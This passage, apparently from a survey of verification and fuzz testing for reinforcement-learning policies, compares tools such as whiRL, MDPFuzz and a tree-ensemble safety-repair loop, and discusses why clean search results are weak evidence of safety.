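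Some of the requirements are that a policy must *eventually* do something, such as raise its sending rate when the network is clear. A run that stops before this happens doesn't break the requirement, because it could still happen later. whiRL therefore looks for a cycle, in which the system returns to an earlier state without having done what it should, and so could repeat the same steps forever. This search would miss an endless run that never repeats a state. Pensieve's states never repeat, because its inputs include the number of video segments left, which falls at every step, so whiRL looks for k bad decisions in a row instead.

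In these tests k counts decisions, so k = 1 examines a single use of the network.

| Policy | Requirement | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Aurora | Eventually change the rate when conditions are excellent | No violation up to k = 10 |
| Aurora | Eventually raise the rate when conditions are excellent | Violation at k = 2 |
| Aurora | Lower the rate at once when many packets are lost | Violation at k = 1 |
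| Aurora | Eventually lower the rate when many packets are lost | No violation up to k = 8; timeout at 9 and 10 |
| Pensieve | Eventually leave the lowest resolution when downloads are fast | Violation at every k from 2 to 8 |
| Pensieve | Eventually avoid high resolutions when downloads are slow | No violation for k from 2 to 8 |
| DeepRM | Four requirements on when to start a job and when to wait | Three violations at k = 1; one requirement proved |

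The violations are specific enough to help a designer. In one, Aurora lowers its sending rate to the minimum and stays there even though the network is clear. In another, it keeps sending at the same rate despite losing a large share of its packets. DeepRM sometimes tries to start a job when all the processors and memory are in use. It is unclear which of DeepRM's requirements whiRL proved. Eliyahu and colleagues list it as the first, that the policy should start a small job when half the resources are free, but they describe the second when reporting the proof, that it should start a single large job when all the resources are free.

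For Aurora, every possible input counted as a starting state, because a congestion controller has to cope with whatever conditions it finds. The requirement to lower the rate at once concerns a single decision, and every state in which the policy might make that decision is already a starting state. If whiRL had found no violation of this requirement at k = 1, the result would therefore have covered runs of any length. A shallow check cannot prove the requirements about what Aurora eventually does, because a longer cycle could still violate them.

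The last Aurora requirement also took longer to check as the number of steps, k, increased. whiRL finished the check in seconds for k up to 3, in minutes for k from 4 to 6, and in hours for k = 7 and 8. At k = 9 and 10, it reached its 24-hour limit.

For Pensieve, the deepest check took about an hour. Each segment of video lasts four seconds, so k = 8 corresponds to a 36-second video of nine segments, including a first segment that has already arrived. The check found no violations on slow downloads for videos up to that length, but a ten-minute video has 150 segments.

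The results apply to modified versions of the three policies. Aurora's original network used a smooth curve that whiRL's solver could not handle, so the team replaced it with a ReLU and retrained the network. Pensieve and DeepRM originally chose among their options at random, with learned probabilities, and the team trained versions that choose without randomness. Eliyahu and colleagues also point out that some of these systems include hand-written rules that override the network when it makes a poor decision, so a violation by the network alone might never affect a user.

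### How deep newer tools reach

Hosseini and colleagues made bounded checks faster for policies with a memory, whose decisions depend on past observations as well as the current one. Their tool first makes a quick estimate of the range of values each variable can take. It uses the ranges at one step to calculate ranges for the next that are certain to include every possible value, and repeats this for every step. If these ranges contain no failure, the proof is finished. If they do, the tool writes a mixed-integer program, using the ranges to identify ReLUs that are always on or always off and need no δ.

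The 2025 tool was tested on Lunar Lander, a simulated spacecraft that has to land in unpredictable wind, by checking whether the spacecraft's tilt stayed below a given angle at a given step. For the tightest angle, an older tool took about 8,600 seconds to check step 5 and reached the 10,000-second limit at step 6. *Bounded and Unbounded Verification of RNN-Based Agents in Non-deterministic Environments* (Hosseini and Lomuscio, 2023) had already introduced a more efficient way of writing the constraints, which cut the time for step 5 to 78 seconds, and the 2025 tool cut it to 50 seconds.

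At step 10 the 2023 method took 1,392 seconds and the newer tool took 396. Hosseini and colleagues describe the speedup at larger depths as around an order of magnitude, but in their timings for the three angles they tried, the newer tool was 3.5 to 4 times as fast at step 10 and less than twice as fast from step 4 to step 7. The largest speedups came in the first few steps, where the quick estimate was often enough. Ten steps is still only a fifth of a second in the standard version of Lunar Lander, where a landing usually takes hundreds of steps.

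*Closing the Loop* extends the idea of starting with quick estimates. Its algorithm first calculates rough limits on where the system can go. If they are too loose to prove safety, it splits the problem in two, for example by treating a ReLU's "on" and "off" cases separately or by halving a range of states, and calculates tighter limits for each part. A graphics processor can work on many parts at once. The paper reports significant improvements over earlier tools but still calls scalability the central obstacle, because the best existing solvers cannot yet handle the network sizes and nonlinear motion found in real autonomous systems.

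## Searching for violations with limited time or trials

Engineers can still run a policy that is far too large for a solver to analyse. Kang, You and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Fuzz Testing for Reinforcement Learning Agents*, tested a driving policy with 1.5 million weights. In each simulated drive, 66 numbers set the route, the weather and the positions of other vehicles. Even if each number could take only two values, there would be about 7 × 10¹⁹ possible drives, and twelve hours of computing was enough for about 2,400 drives.

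An engineer who can do only a few runs can choose set-ups at random or use the results of earlier runs to choose what to try next. Most fuzzers for learned policies take the second approach.

### Breeding new tests from old ones

One well-known fuzzer, MDPFuzz, dates from 2022. Mazouni and Gotlieb (2024), in *Policy Testing with MDPFuzz (Replicability Study)*, describe a simplified version of it that works as follows:

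1. Draw some starting states at random, run the policy from each, and store them in a pool with the total reward that each run earned.
2. Shift each start slightly, run the policy again, and record how much the reward changes. This is the start's *sensitivity*.
3. Pick a start from the pool, with a probability proportional to its sensitivity, and *mutate* it, which means changing it slightly at random.
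4. Run the policy from the mutated start. If the run fails, record the failure. If it only earns less reward than the original did, add the mutated start to the pool.
5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 until the budget runs out.

Reward is the score that the policy is trained to raise, so the fuzzer treats a low reward as a sign that a run nearly failed. If the pool holds two starts with sensitivities of 8 and 2, the fuzzer picks the first four times out of five. Over many rounds, the pool fills with starts from which the policy does badly, and the fuzzer uses most of its budget near them.

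### Steering a run towards failure

MDPFuzz chooses only where a run starts. Jain and colleagues' search also intervenes during the run. When an action in their models has several possible outcomes, the search picks which one happens.

The search needs a score for how close a state is to failure. If the failure condition is that a tank holds more than 100 litres, the score is how many litres short of 100 the tank is. If a failure requires several conditions at once, the search adds up their distances, and if any one of several conditions is enough, it takes the smallest distance. A tank that must neither overflow nor run dry therefore scores 40 when it holds 60 litres, because it is 40 litres from overflowing and 60 from running dry.

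Suppose the policy opens the valve of the hot-water tank at 60 litres and, for simplicity, water moves in whole litres, so the tank will hold 60, 61 or 62 litres a second later. The greedy search always picks 62. Another version picks at random with weights of e^(−distance), which gives 62 litres a 67 per cent chance, 61 litres 24 per cent and 60 litres 9 per cent. Uniform sampling, the unguided baseline, gives each amount a one-third chance. If the policy wrongly left the valve open, the tank would overflow after 21 seconds under the greedy search and after about twice as long under uniform sampling.

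When several outcomes tie for the best score, the search looks two steps ahead, then three, until one state has the best score or the search reaches its lookahead limit. If it finds a failure on the way, it returns that run. If the policy has no further states to reach, the search abandons the run.

Jain and colleagues compared five versions on 13 families of problems. Three looked one step ahead and chose outcomes uniformly, greedily or by weight. The other two had unlimited lookahead and chose greedily or by weight. Each version ran 1,000 times on every problem. In four families, such as balancing a pole on a cart, nothing is random after the starting state is fixed, so all five versions behave identically. In the others, except block stacking, the four guided versions clearly beat uniform sampling. Unlimited lookahead helped most but took by far the longest.

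Jain and colleagues separated avoidable failures from unavoidable ones by working backwards along each unsafe run and testing whether some other policy could have stayed safe from each state. Their best algorithm found at least one fault in 86 per cent of the unsafe runs, and almost always exactly one. Schmalz and Jain later showed that this algorithm's running time can grow exponentially with the number of states, and proposed a replacement that avoids this problem.

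### Why the block-stacking search found nothing

The search found no violations in any of the five versions of Blocksworld, the block-stacking family. The history of the policies suggests that the search did not miss any.

Jain and colleagues picked unsafe policies for the problems they designed themselves, so that there was something to find. For Blocksworld, they reused networks from a year earlier. Jain, Cascioli and colleagues had worked with those networks in *Safety Verification of Tree-Ensemble Policies via Predicate Abstraction*, where they discarded any that failed in simulation runs from 10,000 random starts, so the remaining networks already had a long record without failures.

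The networks come from *Neural Policy Safety Verification via Predicate Abstraction*, in which Vinzent, Sharma and Hoffmann tried to prove 18 Blocksworld networks safe, with a limit of 12 hours for each. They proved 12 safe and ran out of time on five. The remaining one, which stacks eight blocks, was unsafe, with a failure only two steps from a starting state.

So there may have been few or no violations to find. Even the 12 proofs don't quite settle this, because the verification project ends a run if the network picks an impossible move, whereas Jain and colleagues require a policy always to pick a possible one. A network that is safe under the first rule could continue under the second and reach a failure later.

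*Safety Debugging of Tree-Ensemble Action Policies in AI Planning*, by Cascioli, Jain and colleagues, provides better evidence about the search itself. They trained sets of decision trees to imitate the Blocksworld networks, and used the same fuzzing method as the first stage of a loop that repairs policies. Two of these imitations, both for eight blocks, were unsafe from 1.1 and 1.3 per cent of starting states, and the fuzzing found faults in both. The method can therefore find Blocksworld failures when about one starting state in 80 or 90 leads to a failure. The imitation may have introduced the faults, so they are not evidence about the original networks.

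### When guidance costs more than it finds

The full version of MDPFuzz keeps starts that lower the reward, and it also keeps starts whose runs look unfamiliar. This second component was its main selling point. Two statistical models estimate how likely a run's sequence of states is, given the runs so far, and a run with a low estimate counts as novel. This measure of novelty is called *coverage*. It takes two probability calculations per step, or about 800 for a run of 400 steps.

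The MDPFuzz paper reported that coverage led to more faults in all four of its test tasks. Mazouni and Gotlieb tried to reproduce this and found errors in the original code. In a task where several agents navigate together, the pool stored the final states of runs instead of their initial states, so many later tests ended almost immediately. In a task with a walking robot, about a fifth of the mutations changed nothing. Once these errors were fixed, the version without coverage found more faults in three of the four tasks. The exception was driving in CARLA, a realistic traffic simulator.

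Part of the difference was speed. In most tasks, the version without coverage ran as many tests in under six hours as the full version ran in its whole campaign. Mazouni and Gotlieb therefore rewrote both versions from the published description, added three tasks, and gave each method 5,000 runs, regardless of time. The version without coverage still found at least as many faults in every task, including 33 per cent more in CARLA and 175 per cent more in an aircraft collision-avoidance task. Coverage also more than doubled the total running time in every task except CARLA, where the simulator is so slow that the extra calculations add little to the total. Twenty other settings of the coverage models produced no clear improvement.

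The rest of the guidance helped, since both fuzzers beat random testing in six of the seven tasks. The exception was the Lunar Lander simulation. A start in the team's version consists of just two numbers, which describe the initial push on the spacecraft, so they could run the policy from four million evenly spaced pushes and check the search against a map of every failure. About 0.5 per cent of the pushes led to a failure, so 5,000 random runs should find around 25. The failures were clustered, which should help a fuzzer that searches near its worst results, but it did no better than random testing. Mazouni and Gotlieb did not establish why.

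They also plotted where the failures lay. In CARLA and the navigation task, random testing found failures scattered widely, while the fuzzers concentrated on clusters that random testing had covered thinly. In the aircraft task, each method found some failures that the others missed. The plots are only a rough guide because they reduce up to 406 dimensions to two, but they suggest that a clean result from one method would not rule out failures that another would find.

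### Hours or runs

In a larger comparison, Kang and colleagues ran five fuzzers and plain random testing for 12 hours each on three tasks, and repeated everything with five random seeds. They used the version of MDPFuzz that was updated after the replication. The table shows average results for a walking robot and for driving in CARLA, with the standard deviation between seeds for driving.

| Method | Walking: runs | Walking: crashes | Crashes per 100 runs | Driving: runs | Driving: crashes |
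|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MDPFuzz | 359,301 | 11,945 | 3.3 | 1,909 | 291 ± 160 |
| Random testing | 444,764 | 8,026 | 1.8 | 2,377 | 157 ± 7 |
| QDFuzz | 131,919 | 7,330 | 5.6 | 2,175 | 195 ± 133 |
| G-Model | 100,906 | 1,050 | 1.0 | 2,380 | 188 ± 18 |
| CureFuzz | 87,379 | 1,000 | 1.1 | 2,217 | 140 ± 58 |
| SeqDivFuzz | 7,413 | 97 | 1.3 | 2,067 | 77 ± 52 |

MDPFuzz is the best method for the walking robot when methods are compared by search time, but QDFuzz, which searches for failures that differ from one another, is the best when they are compared by number of runs. At the same rates, QDFuzz would have found about 5,600 crashes in 100,000 runs and MDPFuzz about 3,300. A search time of 12 hours is therefore hard to interpret without the number of runs, since one method completed 444,764 runs in that time and another completed 7,413. Random testing came second on this task mainly because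 it spends no time deciding what to try.

For driving, the number of crashes MDPFuzz found varied widely with the random seed. The standard deviation is more than half the average, so an unlucky campaign could easily find fewer crashes than random testing usually does. A team that runs only one campaign cannot know whether it was unlucky.

Crash counts can also make a search look better than it is when it keeps finding the same kind of crash. Kang and colleagues grouped the driving crashes by how the car behaved. The 291 crashes found by MDPFuzz fell into only two groups, while the 157 from random testing fell into about six, and the 188 from G-Model, which generates unusual set-ups with a diffusion model, fell into about ten. For a clean check, the number of groups is probably more relevant than the number of crashes, because the worry is that the check missed a whole kind of failure.

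Kang and colleagues also report that the methods rarely found crashes from the same starting states, and recommend combining them. The small overlap is weaker evidence for combining them than it seems, because if a start consists of dozens of finely graded numbers, two searches of exactly the same region would seldom hit identical starts. The differences between the groups are a better reason to use several methods.

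All of these policies fail fairly often. Under random testing, the failure rates were 1.6 per cent for walking, 7.2 per cent for driving and 1.1 per cent for the third task, in which a car has to climb a hill. The hill and driving figures include runs that merely failed to reach the goal in time. The same ranking may not hold for policies that fail once in ten million runs, where a check that finds no failures is most likely to mislead.

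### Failures that no number of trials can reach

Some limits of a search, such as the length of each run, remain no matter how much time or how many trials it has. The 200-step tank check has this limit. Each run in the walking task lasts 300 steps, so a robot that would first fall at step 301 passes.

The range of starting conditions has the same effect. For the hill-climbing car, Kang and colleagues varied the starting position but kept the starting speed fixed. Mazouni and Gotlieb kept the lunar landscape fixed so they could repeat runs exactly. Both choices are reasonable for comparing fuzzers, but a lander that crashes only on steep ground would pass every test on a flat site.

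Guidance can lead the search away from a failure. The score that Jain and colleagues use measures only the quantities in the failure condition. If failure means that a car touches a wall, the score depends on the distance to the wall and ignores speed. It therefore ranks a car creeping along one metre from the wall as closer to failure than a car 30 metres away doing 100 kilometres an hour, though the second car can no longer stop in time. Lookahead helps only if it extends far enough to reach the crash, and the search uses it only when scores tie.

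The rule for what counts as a failure can also cause a search to miss violations. Some randomly generated set-ups are impossible for any driver, so Kang and colleagues counted a crash only if a second, more reliable policy completed the same task. The second policy failed in 2.5 per cent of random driving set-ups. The rule leaves out any crash where both policies failed, even if a better driver could have avoided it.

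### When the discoveries stop

People who run long searches often watch a *discovery curve*, which plots the number of different things found against the effort spent. The curve typically rises steeply and then flattens. The flattening does not prove that little is left to find, although it can tempt people to stop searching.

A curve also flattens when the search is stuck. Suppose each run starts from a number between 0 and 100, the policy fails only from starts between 90 and 92, and the reward has a low point at 20. A search that begins at 25, moves by at most 1 at a time and keeps only changes that lower the reward will settle near 20. Its curve will then stay flat, even over a million runs, although about one in 50 random starts would expose the failure.

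Böhme (2018), in *STADS*, recorded a milder case in ordinary software. He ran AFL, a widely used fuzzer, on an image-decoding library. AFL mutates input files and keeps those that make the program do something new. It had executed 61.5 per cent of the program's statements after one minute and 70.5 per cent after ten. A forecast based on coverage up to that point gave 71.7 per cent at 15 minutes, but the true figure was 83.3 per cent. Böhme attributes the jump to the way AFL adapts its inputs to what it has found, which the forecast could not account for.

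Another common rule is to stop after a quiet period, such as 15 minutes without a discovery. Böhme found that the gap between discoveries is very erratic, often changing by a factor of up to 10,000 several times within a minute. After 12 hours of the same campaign, AFL had found nothing new for 18 minutes, so a 15-minute rule would have ended the search. After 24 hours, AFL had made its latest discovery only 31 seconds earlier, even though discoveries had become about nine times rarer.

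### Estimating the chance of something new

Böhme's alternative comes from ecology, where researchers who have caught a limited number of insects want to know how many species they have missed. The *Good–Turing estimate* uses the species caught exactly once. If n trials have produced f₁ kinds of result that occurred only once, the chance that the next trial shows a new kind is about

f₁ / n.

If we set aside one of the n trials at random, its kind is missing from the others exactly when that kind occurred only once, which has probability f₁/n. The trial set aside stands in for the next one, so f₁/n estimates the probability that the next trial will be of a kind not yet seen.

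In Böhme's image-library campaign, a kind is a path through the program, together with whether the program crashed.

| | After 12 hours | After 24 hours |
|---|---|---|
| Inputs tried | 63.6 million | 124.8 million |
| Paths seen exactly once | 447 | 95 |
| Estimated chance that the next input is new | 7 in a million | 0.8 in a million |
| Inputs needed for the next new path, on average | 142,000 | 1.3 million |

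AFL found no crash, so a crash would be a new kind of result, and the estimated chance that the next input causes one is at most 0.8 in a million. In the table, the effort needed to find one more path rose ninefold as the total effort doubled.

The same calculation works for a policy. An engineer might sort 1,000 runs by their rough course and by whether they failed. If 20 kinds occurred exactly once and no run failed, the chance that the next run is of a new kind is about 2 per cent. The chance that it fails is no higher, because a failure would be a new kind. Independent runs allow tighter bounds on the chance of failure itself, so Good–Turing is more useful for estimating how much unfamiliar behaviour is left.

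The estimate depends on how the engineer defines a kind. If the engineer sorts runs into only two or three broad kinds, there will soon be no kind that has occurred exactly once, and the estimate will be zero. This doesn't mean that the chance of failure is zero.

The estimate also applies only to the next trial by the same search, not to deployment, where a fuzzer does not choose the situations the policy meets. *Assurances in Software Testing* (2018) describes the estimate as the chance that an attacker finds a flaw the assessor missed, provided that the attacker's resources and fuzzer are no better than the assessor's.

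Guided search causes a deeper problem. The argument about setting one trial aside assumes that all trials come from the same source, but a fuzzer changes what it tries as it learns. The stuck search from the earlier example produces near-copies of the same run, so hardly any kind occurs only once and the estimate falls towards zero, even though 2 per cent of all starts still fail. Böhme tested the method on six programs, with 8.2 months of fuzzing in total, and found that the estimates became more accurate as campaigns went on, despite AFL's adaptive choices. This is encouraging for AFL, but none of the six programs was a learned policy, and *Assurances in Software Testing* lists as future work methods for cases where the assumptions fail.

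Böhme's figures also show that an estimate of the total left to find can be too low. A related formula puts the number of undiscovered paths at roughly f₁²/(2f₂), where f₁ is the number of paths seen once and f₂ the number seen twice. After 12 hours, these counts were 447 and 70, which gives about 1,430 undiscovered paths. After 24 hours, they were 95 and 42, which gives about 107, and the campaign looked 98 per cent complete. AFL then found about 300 more paths over the next six days.

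### Testing the search with planted faults

All the estimates so far rely on cases the search has already tried. Engineers can test more directly whether a search would find a failure by planting a fault. They alter the policy or its environment so that a known failure becomes possible, then run the search with its usual limit on time or trials. If the search misses the planted fault, its clean result on the original policy is weak evidence that the policy has no faults of that sort.

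The control program that Pérez-Acle ran alongside his Goldbach program did this on a small scale, since he knew it would fail at step 1,001. The map of Lunar Lander failures does it more thoroughly, using natural failures instead of planted ones. It revealed a weakness in both fuzzers that their fault counts alone would not have shown.

Planted faults have to resemble the failures people are worried about. A 200-step search of the 100-unit tank would catch an overflow planted at step 151, but that would not show whether the search could find the overflow at step 501. It is better to plant faults at several depths. Suppose an engineer plants five faults that appear after 10 steps, five after 100, five after 1,000 and five after 10,000, and the search finds 5, 5, 2 and 0 of them. A clean result from this search is evidence against failures within about 100 steps, much weaker evidence at 1,000,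 and almost no evidence at 10,000. The engineer can also vary how rare the faults are, planting some that appear from one start in a hundred, some from one in ten thousand, and so on.

Software engineers have also used planted faults to estimate how many real ones remain. If a search finds 18 of 20 planted faults and 9 real ones, it seems to catch 90 per cent of faults, which suggests 10 real faults in total and one still hidden. When the search finds no real faults, this method can't show how many are hidden, because the estimate is zero whether the search caught 18 of the planted faults or only 2. The catch rate may also be too high, because people plant the faults they can think of, and those are probably easier to find than the ones they can't.

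Policies already known to be unsafe avoid some of that bias because nobody designed their failures. For example, the eight-block network that Vinzent and colleagues proved unsafe could be used to test a Blocksworld fuzzer. Its failure is only two steps from a starting state, so if 1,000 attempts did not find it, the problem would be how the fuzzer chose starting states or outcomes, and longer runs would not help.

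## Repairing a policy until the check finds nothing

An engineer whose search finds violations can repair the policy and search again until the search finds nothing. Cascioli and colleagues automated this cycle for policies built from decision trees. Jörg Hoffmann, one of the team, described it in the PRL workshop's *PRL @ ICAPS 2026* (2026) as a "fully automatic safety debugging loop" that ends by verifying that the repaired policy is safe. In the team's main results, this verification succeeded for 6 of 21 policies.

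### How the loop changes a decision

Each policy starts with 20 trees. A tree checks up to five conditions on the state, such as whether the speed is below 3, and the results lead to a *leaf*, which holds a score for every action. The policy adds the scores from all its trees and picks the available action with the highest total.

The loop has five steps:

1. Fuzz the policy from a fixed set of at most 10,000 starting states, called the *debugging states*.
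2. Locate the faults on the unsafe runs.
3. Change the leaf scores so that the policy picks a different action in every fault state found so far.
4. Repeat steps 1 to 3 until no new faults turn up.
5. Run a verifier, which tries to cover every run in the model. If it finds a violation, return to step 2 with that run. If it proves the policy safe or runs out of time or memory, stop.

Each round may spend 12 hours on finding and locating faults, 3 hours on repair and 12 hours on verification. The whole loop may take 72 hours.

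Step 2 is needed because most decisions on an unsafe run may be good. A car might stop at 17 red lights before it drives too fast, and a repair should leave those 17 decisions unchanged.

Suppose a truck is approaching the end of a road and the policy has only three trees. The leaves reached in this state give "accelerate" scores of 3, 2 and 1, and "brake" scores of 1, 2 and 2. The totals are 6 and 5, so the truck accelerates, which is a fault. Lowering one of the "accelerate" scores by slightly more than 1 makes the truck brake. It also lowers the score for "accelerate" in every other state that reaches the same leaf. This may correct similar faults in those states, but it may also change decisions that were fine.

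A solver looks for the smallest such change. Let v(l, a) be the score that leaf l gives to action a, v′(l, a) the new score, and L(s) the leaves that state s reaches, one per tree. The solver minimises the total change, Σ |v′(l, a) − v(l, a)|, subject to one condition for each fault (s, a):

Σ v′(l, a) < max over b ≠ a of Σ v′(l, b),

where both sums run over the leaves in L(s) and b is any other action available in s. This is a mixed-integer linear program, because the solver has to choose which other action will beat a.

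Sometimes changing the scores cannot repair the policy. If two fault states reach the same leaf in every tree, the policy must act the same way in both, even if one requires braking and the other requires accelerating. The loop then adds a tree that separates them.

The repair guarantees only that the policy's action changes in each fault state. The new action may also be a fault, which a later round has to find. The loop keeps all the earlier faults in its list of conditions, so the policy cannot go back to an action that the loop has already rejected.

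### Why "no new faults" does not mean "no faults"

Cascioli and colleagues state that a round that finds no new faults does not imply the policy is safe, because fuzzing and fault location both have limited time and memory. The fuzzer may never generate the unsafe run, or the analysis may fail to locate the fault in a run that the fuzzer did generate.

Schmalz and Jain show that the second stage can require following a huge number of paths, even on a small model. In their example, states are arranged in layers, and the number of paths doubles with each layer. With 40 layers, the model has only 82 states, none of them a failure, but the loop's analysis would have to follow about a trillion paths to find that the first state is safe. The analysis is fast on most of the team's problems, but for one policy that balances a pendulum, it ran out of memory in the first round. Cascioli and colleagues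 therefore list zero faults for that policy, although the policy was unsafe from 0.5 per cent of the starting states they used for evaluation.

Two theorems describe what the loop would do without limits. If the model has finitely many states, repeated fuzzing, fault location and repair will eventually fix every fault. If a safe policy also exists from every starting state, the full loop, including the verifier, ends with a policy that it has proved safe.

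In the argument for the first theorem, the fuzzer has some chance of generating any run of the policy, so given enough time, each remaining fault will appear in a run it generates. The analysis then locates the fault, and the repair removes it for good. With 1,000 states and four actions, there are at most 3,000 faults to remove, because every safe state has at least one action that is not a fault.

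This argument requires unlimited time. If each attempt has a one-in-a-billion chance of producing a faulty run, the fuzzer will need a billion attempts on average to find one, and the theorem gives no upper limit on the time. The first theorem also provides no way to tell when the last fault has been removed, which is why the second needs a verifier. With infinitely many states, as in the team's three control problems, fault location and verification may never finish.

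The experiments also depart from one of the theorems' assumptions. When there are more than 10,000 starting states, the fuzzer starts runs only from the fixed set of debugging states, so it has no chance of generating a run from any other starting state. Even unlimited fuzzing would miss a fault that the policy reaches only from those other states.

### Results for 21 policies

To measure the effect of the repairs, Cascioli and colleagues drew a separate set of 10,000 *evaluation states* and calculated the share from which each policy was unsafe. The table shows about half of their main results. In the "line" problems, a truck carries packages along a row of locations and must not drive off either end. On icy roads, the outcomes of its actions are partly random, and "Park" adds a parking action. The numbers in brackets distinguish versions of different sizes.

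| Policy | Unsafe before repair | Unsafe after loop without verifier | Unsafe after full loop | Verifier calls | Final outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 blocks (CI) | 1.1% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 1 | Proved safe |
| Beluga (5 jigs) | 100% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 1 | Proved safe |
| 2 way line (15, 10) Icy | 100% | 29.3% | 0.0% | 2 | Proved safe |
| 8 blocks (CA) | 1.3% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 6 | Verifier out of time |
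| Transport | 2.3% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 8 | Verifier out of time |
| Follow Car | 22.4% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 1 | Verifier out of memory |
| 2 way line (30, 20) | 80.9% | 0.3% | 0.3% | 1 | Verifier out of time |
| 1 way line (30, 20) | 100% | 1.2% | 1.2% | 1 | Verifier out of time |
| 2 way line (30, 20) Icy + Park | 70.4% | 12.3% | 12.3% | 1 | Verifier out of time |
| 1 way line (30, 20) Icy + Park | 99.9% | 21.1% | 21.1% | 1 | Verifier out of time |
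| 1 way line (15, 10) Icy | 100% | 100% | 100% | 1 | Stopped |

Of the 21 policies, the verifier proved six safe. For another eight, the share of unsafe evaluation states was zero to one decimal place, but the verifier ran out of time or memory. Four more timed out with some evaluation states still unsafe. For two policies, the loop ran out of time or memory before it reached the verifier. The last policy drives on ice where no policy can guarantee safety, and the verifier found an unsafe run that contained no fault, so there was nothing to repair.

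The four policies with unsafe evaluation states show most clearly that a policy can pass its final search and still be unsafe. The loop calls the verifier only after a round that finds no new faults, so all four had passed their final search. One of them was still unsafe from more than a fifth of the evaluation states. Either the repairs had protected the debugging states better than other states, or the fuzzer was missing failures from its own starting states. Cascioli and colleagues do not report how many debugging states were still unsafe, a number that would help distinguish between the two explanations.

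Repairing a policy to make it safer can also make it less useful. Most of the repaired policies reached their goals at least as often as before, but one block-stacking policy reached its goal in only 37 per cent of runs, down from 92 per cent, because the repairs made it get stuck in loops, which still counts as safe.

### What the verifier found after fuzzing had stopped finding faults

The verifier made the largest difference in 2 way line (15, 10) Icy. Fuzzing and repair alone left 29.3 per cent of the evaluation states unsafe. In the full loop, the verifier found a violation and, after further repairs, proved the new policy safe.

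This is the only policy in the main results whose measured safety improved with the verifier. For every other policy that completed the loop, fuzzing and repair alone reached the same safety percentage, usually in an hour or less. Cascioli and colleagues conclude that fuzzing is typically enough to detect unsafe behaviour. It certainly takes much less time, since many of the verifier's attempts ran to the 12-hour limit. They also write that the loop without verification never took more than an hour, but they list 45 hours of repair for Beluga (5 jigs), a problem about unloading aircraft parts.

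The full results cover 47 policies and include a second large difference. For 2 way line (17, 10) Icy, fuzzing and repair left 45.9 per cent of the evaluation states unsafe, while the full loop left none unsafe and produced a proof. Verification took 35 minutes.

The loops with and without the verifier can also end with equal percentages of unsafe states when the verifier has found violations that the fuzzer missed. In Transport, a truck must not cross a bridge with too many packages. The loop without the verifier ended with 0.0 per cent of evaluation states unsafe, yet the full loop called the verifier eight times. It calls the verifier again only if the previous call returned an unsafe run, so if the loop worked as described, the first seven calls all found violations that the fuzzer had missed. The same reasoning implies five such calls for 8 blocks (CA). Cascioli and colleagues mention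 only one benchmark in which the verifier found violations that the fuzzer had missed, perhaps because they counted only cases where the percentage changed.

For Transport, the policy that passed fuzzing was very probably unsafe, even though its measured rate was zero. The final policy's safety is unknown because the eighth call timed out.

Better verifiers could settle some of these cases. By default, the loop uses Jain and colleagues' predicate-abstraction method, which groups similar states together. *Safety Verification of Additive Tree Ensemble Policies via Symbolic Search*, by Schubert and Höller, presents a method that explores whole sets of states one step at a time. On a different Transport policy, this method found a violation in 2 seconds, while predicate abstraction took 18 minutes. For one policy that stacks eight blocks, it reached no final answer but proved that no unsafe run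 of up to 28 steps exists.

### Why the last clean check is weaker than a first one

Suppose a policy fails from one starting state in 1,000. A check of 10,000 random starts should find about ten failures, and the chance that it finds none is about 1 in 22,000. A clean first check, before any repairs, is therefore strong evidence against a failure rate this high.

Suppose the check finds ten failures, and an engineer corrects those ten cases individually and repeats the check from the same 10,000 starts. The second check will find no failures, but the policy still fails from almost one in 1,000 of the other starts. The engineer changed the policy until it passed this check, so passing it is no longer good evidence about other starts.

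Drawing new starts in every round would help, but the loop would still have many chances to stop too early, because it stops fuzzing as soon as one check finds nothing. Suppose each check has a 5 per cent chance of finding nothing in a policy that is still unsafe. Beluga (5 jigs) took 22 rounds. If a policy stayed unsafe through 22 independent checks, the chance that at least one would find nothing is 1 − 0.95²², or about 68 per cent.

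Repair also changes which faults remain. A badly trained policy probably has some faults that the fuzzer finds easily and others that it seldom reaches. If an unrepaired policy has no easily found faults, its training probably went well, which is a reason to expect few hard-to-find ones. After repair, the easily found faults are missing because the loop removed them, so their absence is much weaker evidence that there are few others.

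Repair can still be useful. A repaired policy may well be safer than one that passed its first check with a smaller budget. But measuring how much the repairs improved safety requires evidence that did not guide them.

### What separate evaluation states add

The evaluation states provide such evidence. Cascioli and colleagues drew them at random from the same starting conditions as the debugging states and removed any overlap. If the repairs worked only for the debugging states, the policy would improve little or not at all on the evaluation states.

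The team tested a repair method that does exactly this. For each fault, a *penalty tree* lowers the score of one action in one state and changes nothing else, apart from a tiny margin in problems with continuous values. In Follow Car, where a car must not hit the one in front, the loop found 2,224 faults, close to the 2,240 unsafe starts expected among 10,000 debugging states at the original rate of 22.4 per cent. Penalty trees corrected all 2,224 decisions, but the unsafe share of evaluation states stayed at 22.4 per cent. Changing the leaf scores to correct the same faults reduced that share to 0.0 per cent, so those repairs carried over to states the loop had never used. Testing only on the debugging states could have made the two methods look much more alike.

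Five of the 21 cases had fewer than 10,000 possible starting states, so the team used all of them for both debugging and evaluation. The evaluation therefore covers every starting state in these cases, but it is not independent of the repairs.

Even with separate states, an unsafe policy can get a result of 0 per cent. Most of the problems have far more than 10,000 starting states. If a billion are possible and the policy is unsafe from 10,000 of them, a random sample of 10,000 has about a 90 per cent chance of including no unsafe states. The reported figures are also rounded, so 0.0 per cent could mean as many as four unsafe states in the sample.

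The test of each state can also miss failures. The team examined every state the policy could reach from a given start, unless that was too much work, in which case they sampled 100 runs and counted the start as safe if none failed. If 1 per cent of runs from a start end in failure, 100 runs will miss the problem about 37 per cent of the time, and rarer failures are even easier to miss.

Evaluation states also stop being independent once they guide a repair. If a team finds that 21.1 per cent of them are unsafe, adds those states to the debugging set and restarts the loop, it needs a new sample to evaluate the result. It also needs a new sample if it tries several repaired policies and keeps the one with the best score.

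New starting states do not help with failures that the evaluation method itself tends to miss, so it is also useful to search with a different method. Kang and colleagues retrained policies on the crashes that each fuzzer had found, then searched again for 12 hours, both with the same fuzzer and with others. Retraining on QDFuzz's crashes reduced the number of crashes found the most, by 41.5 per cent. But the repairs that carried over best to other fuzzers came from SeqDivFuzz, which had found the fewest crashes in the walking and driving tasks. Kang and colleagues also warn that retraining can introduce *regression faults*, new failures in cases that the policy used to handle correctly. A search that concentrates on the old crashes could easily miss these faults.

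## What clean trials say about the chance of failure

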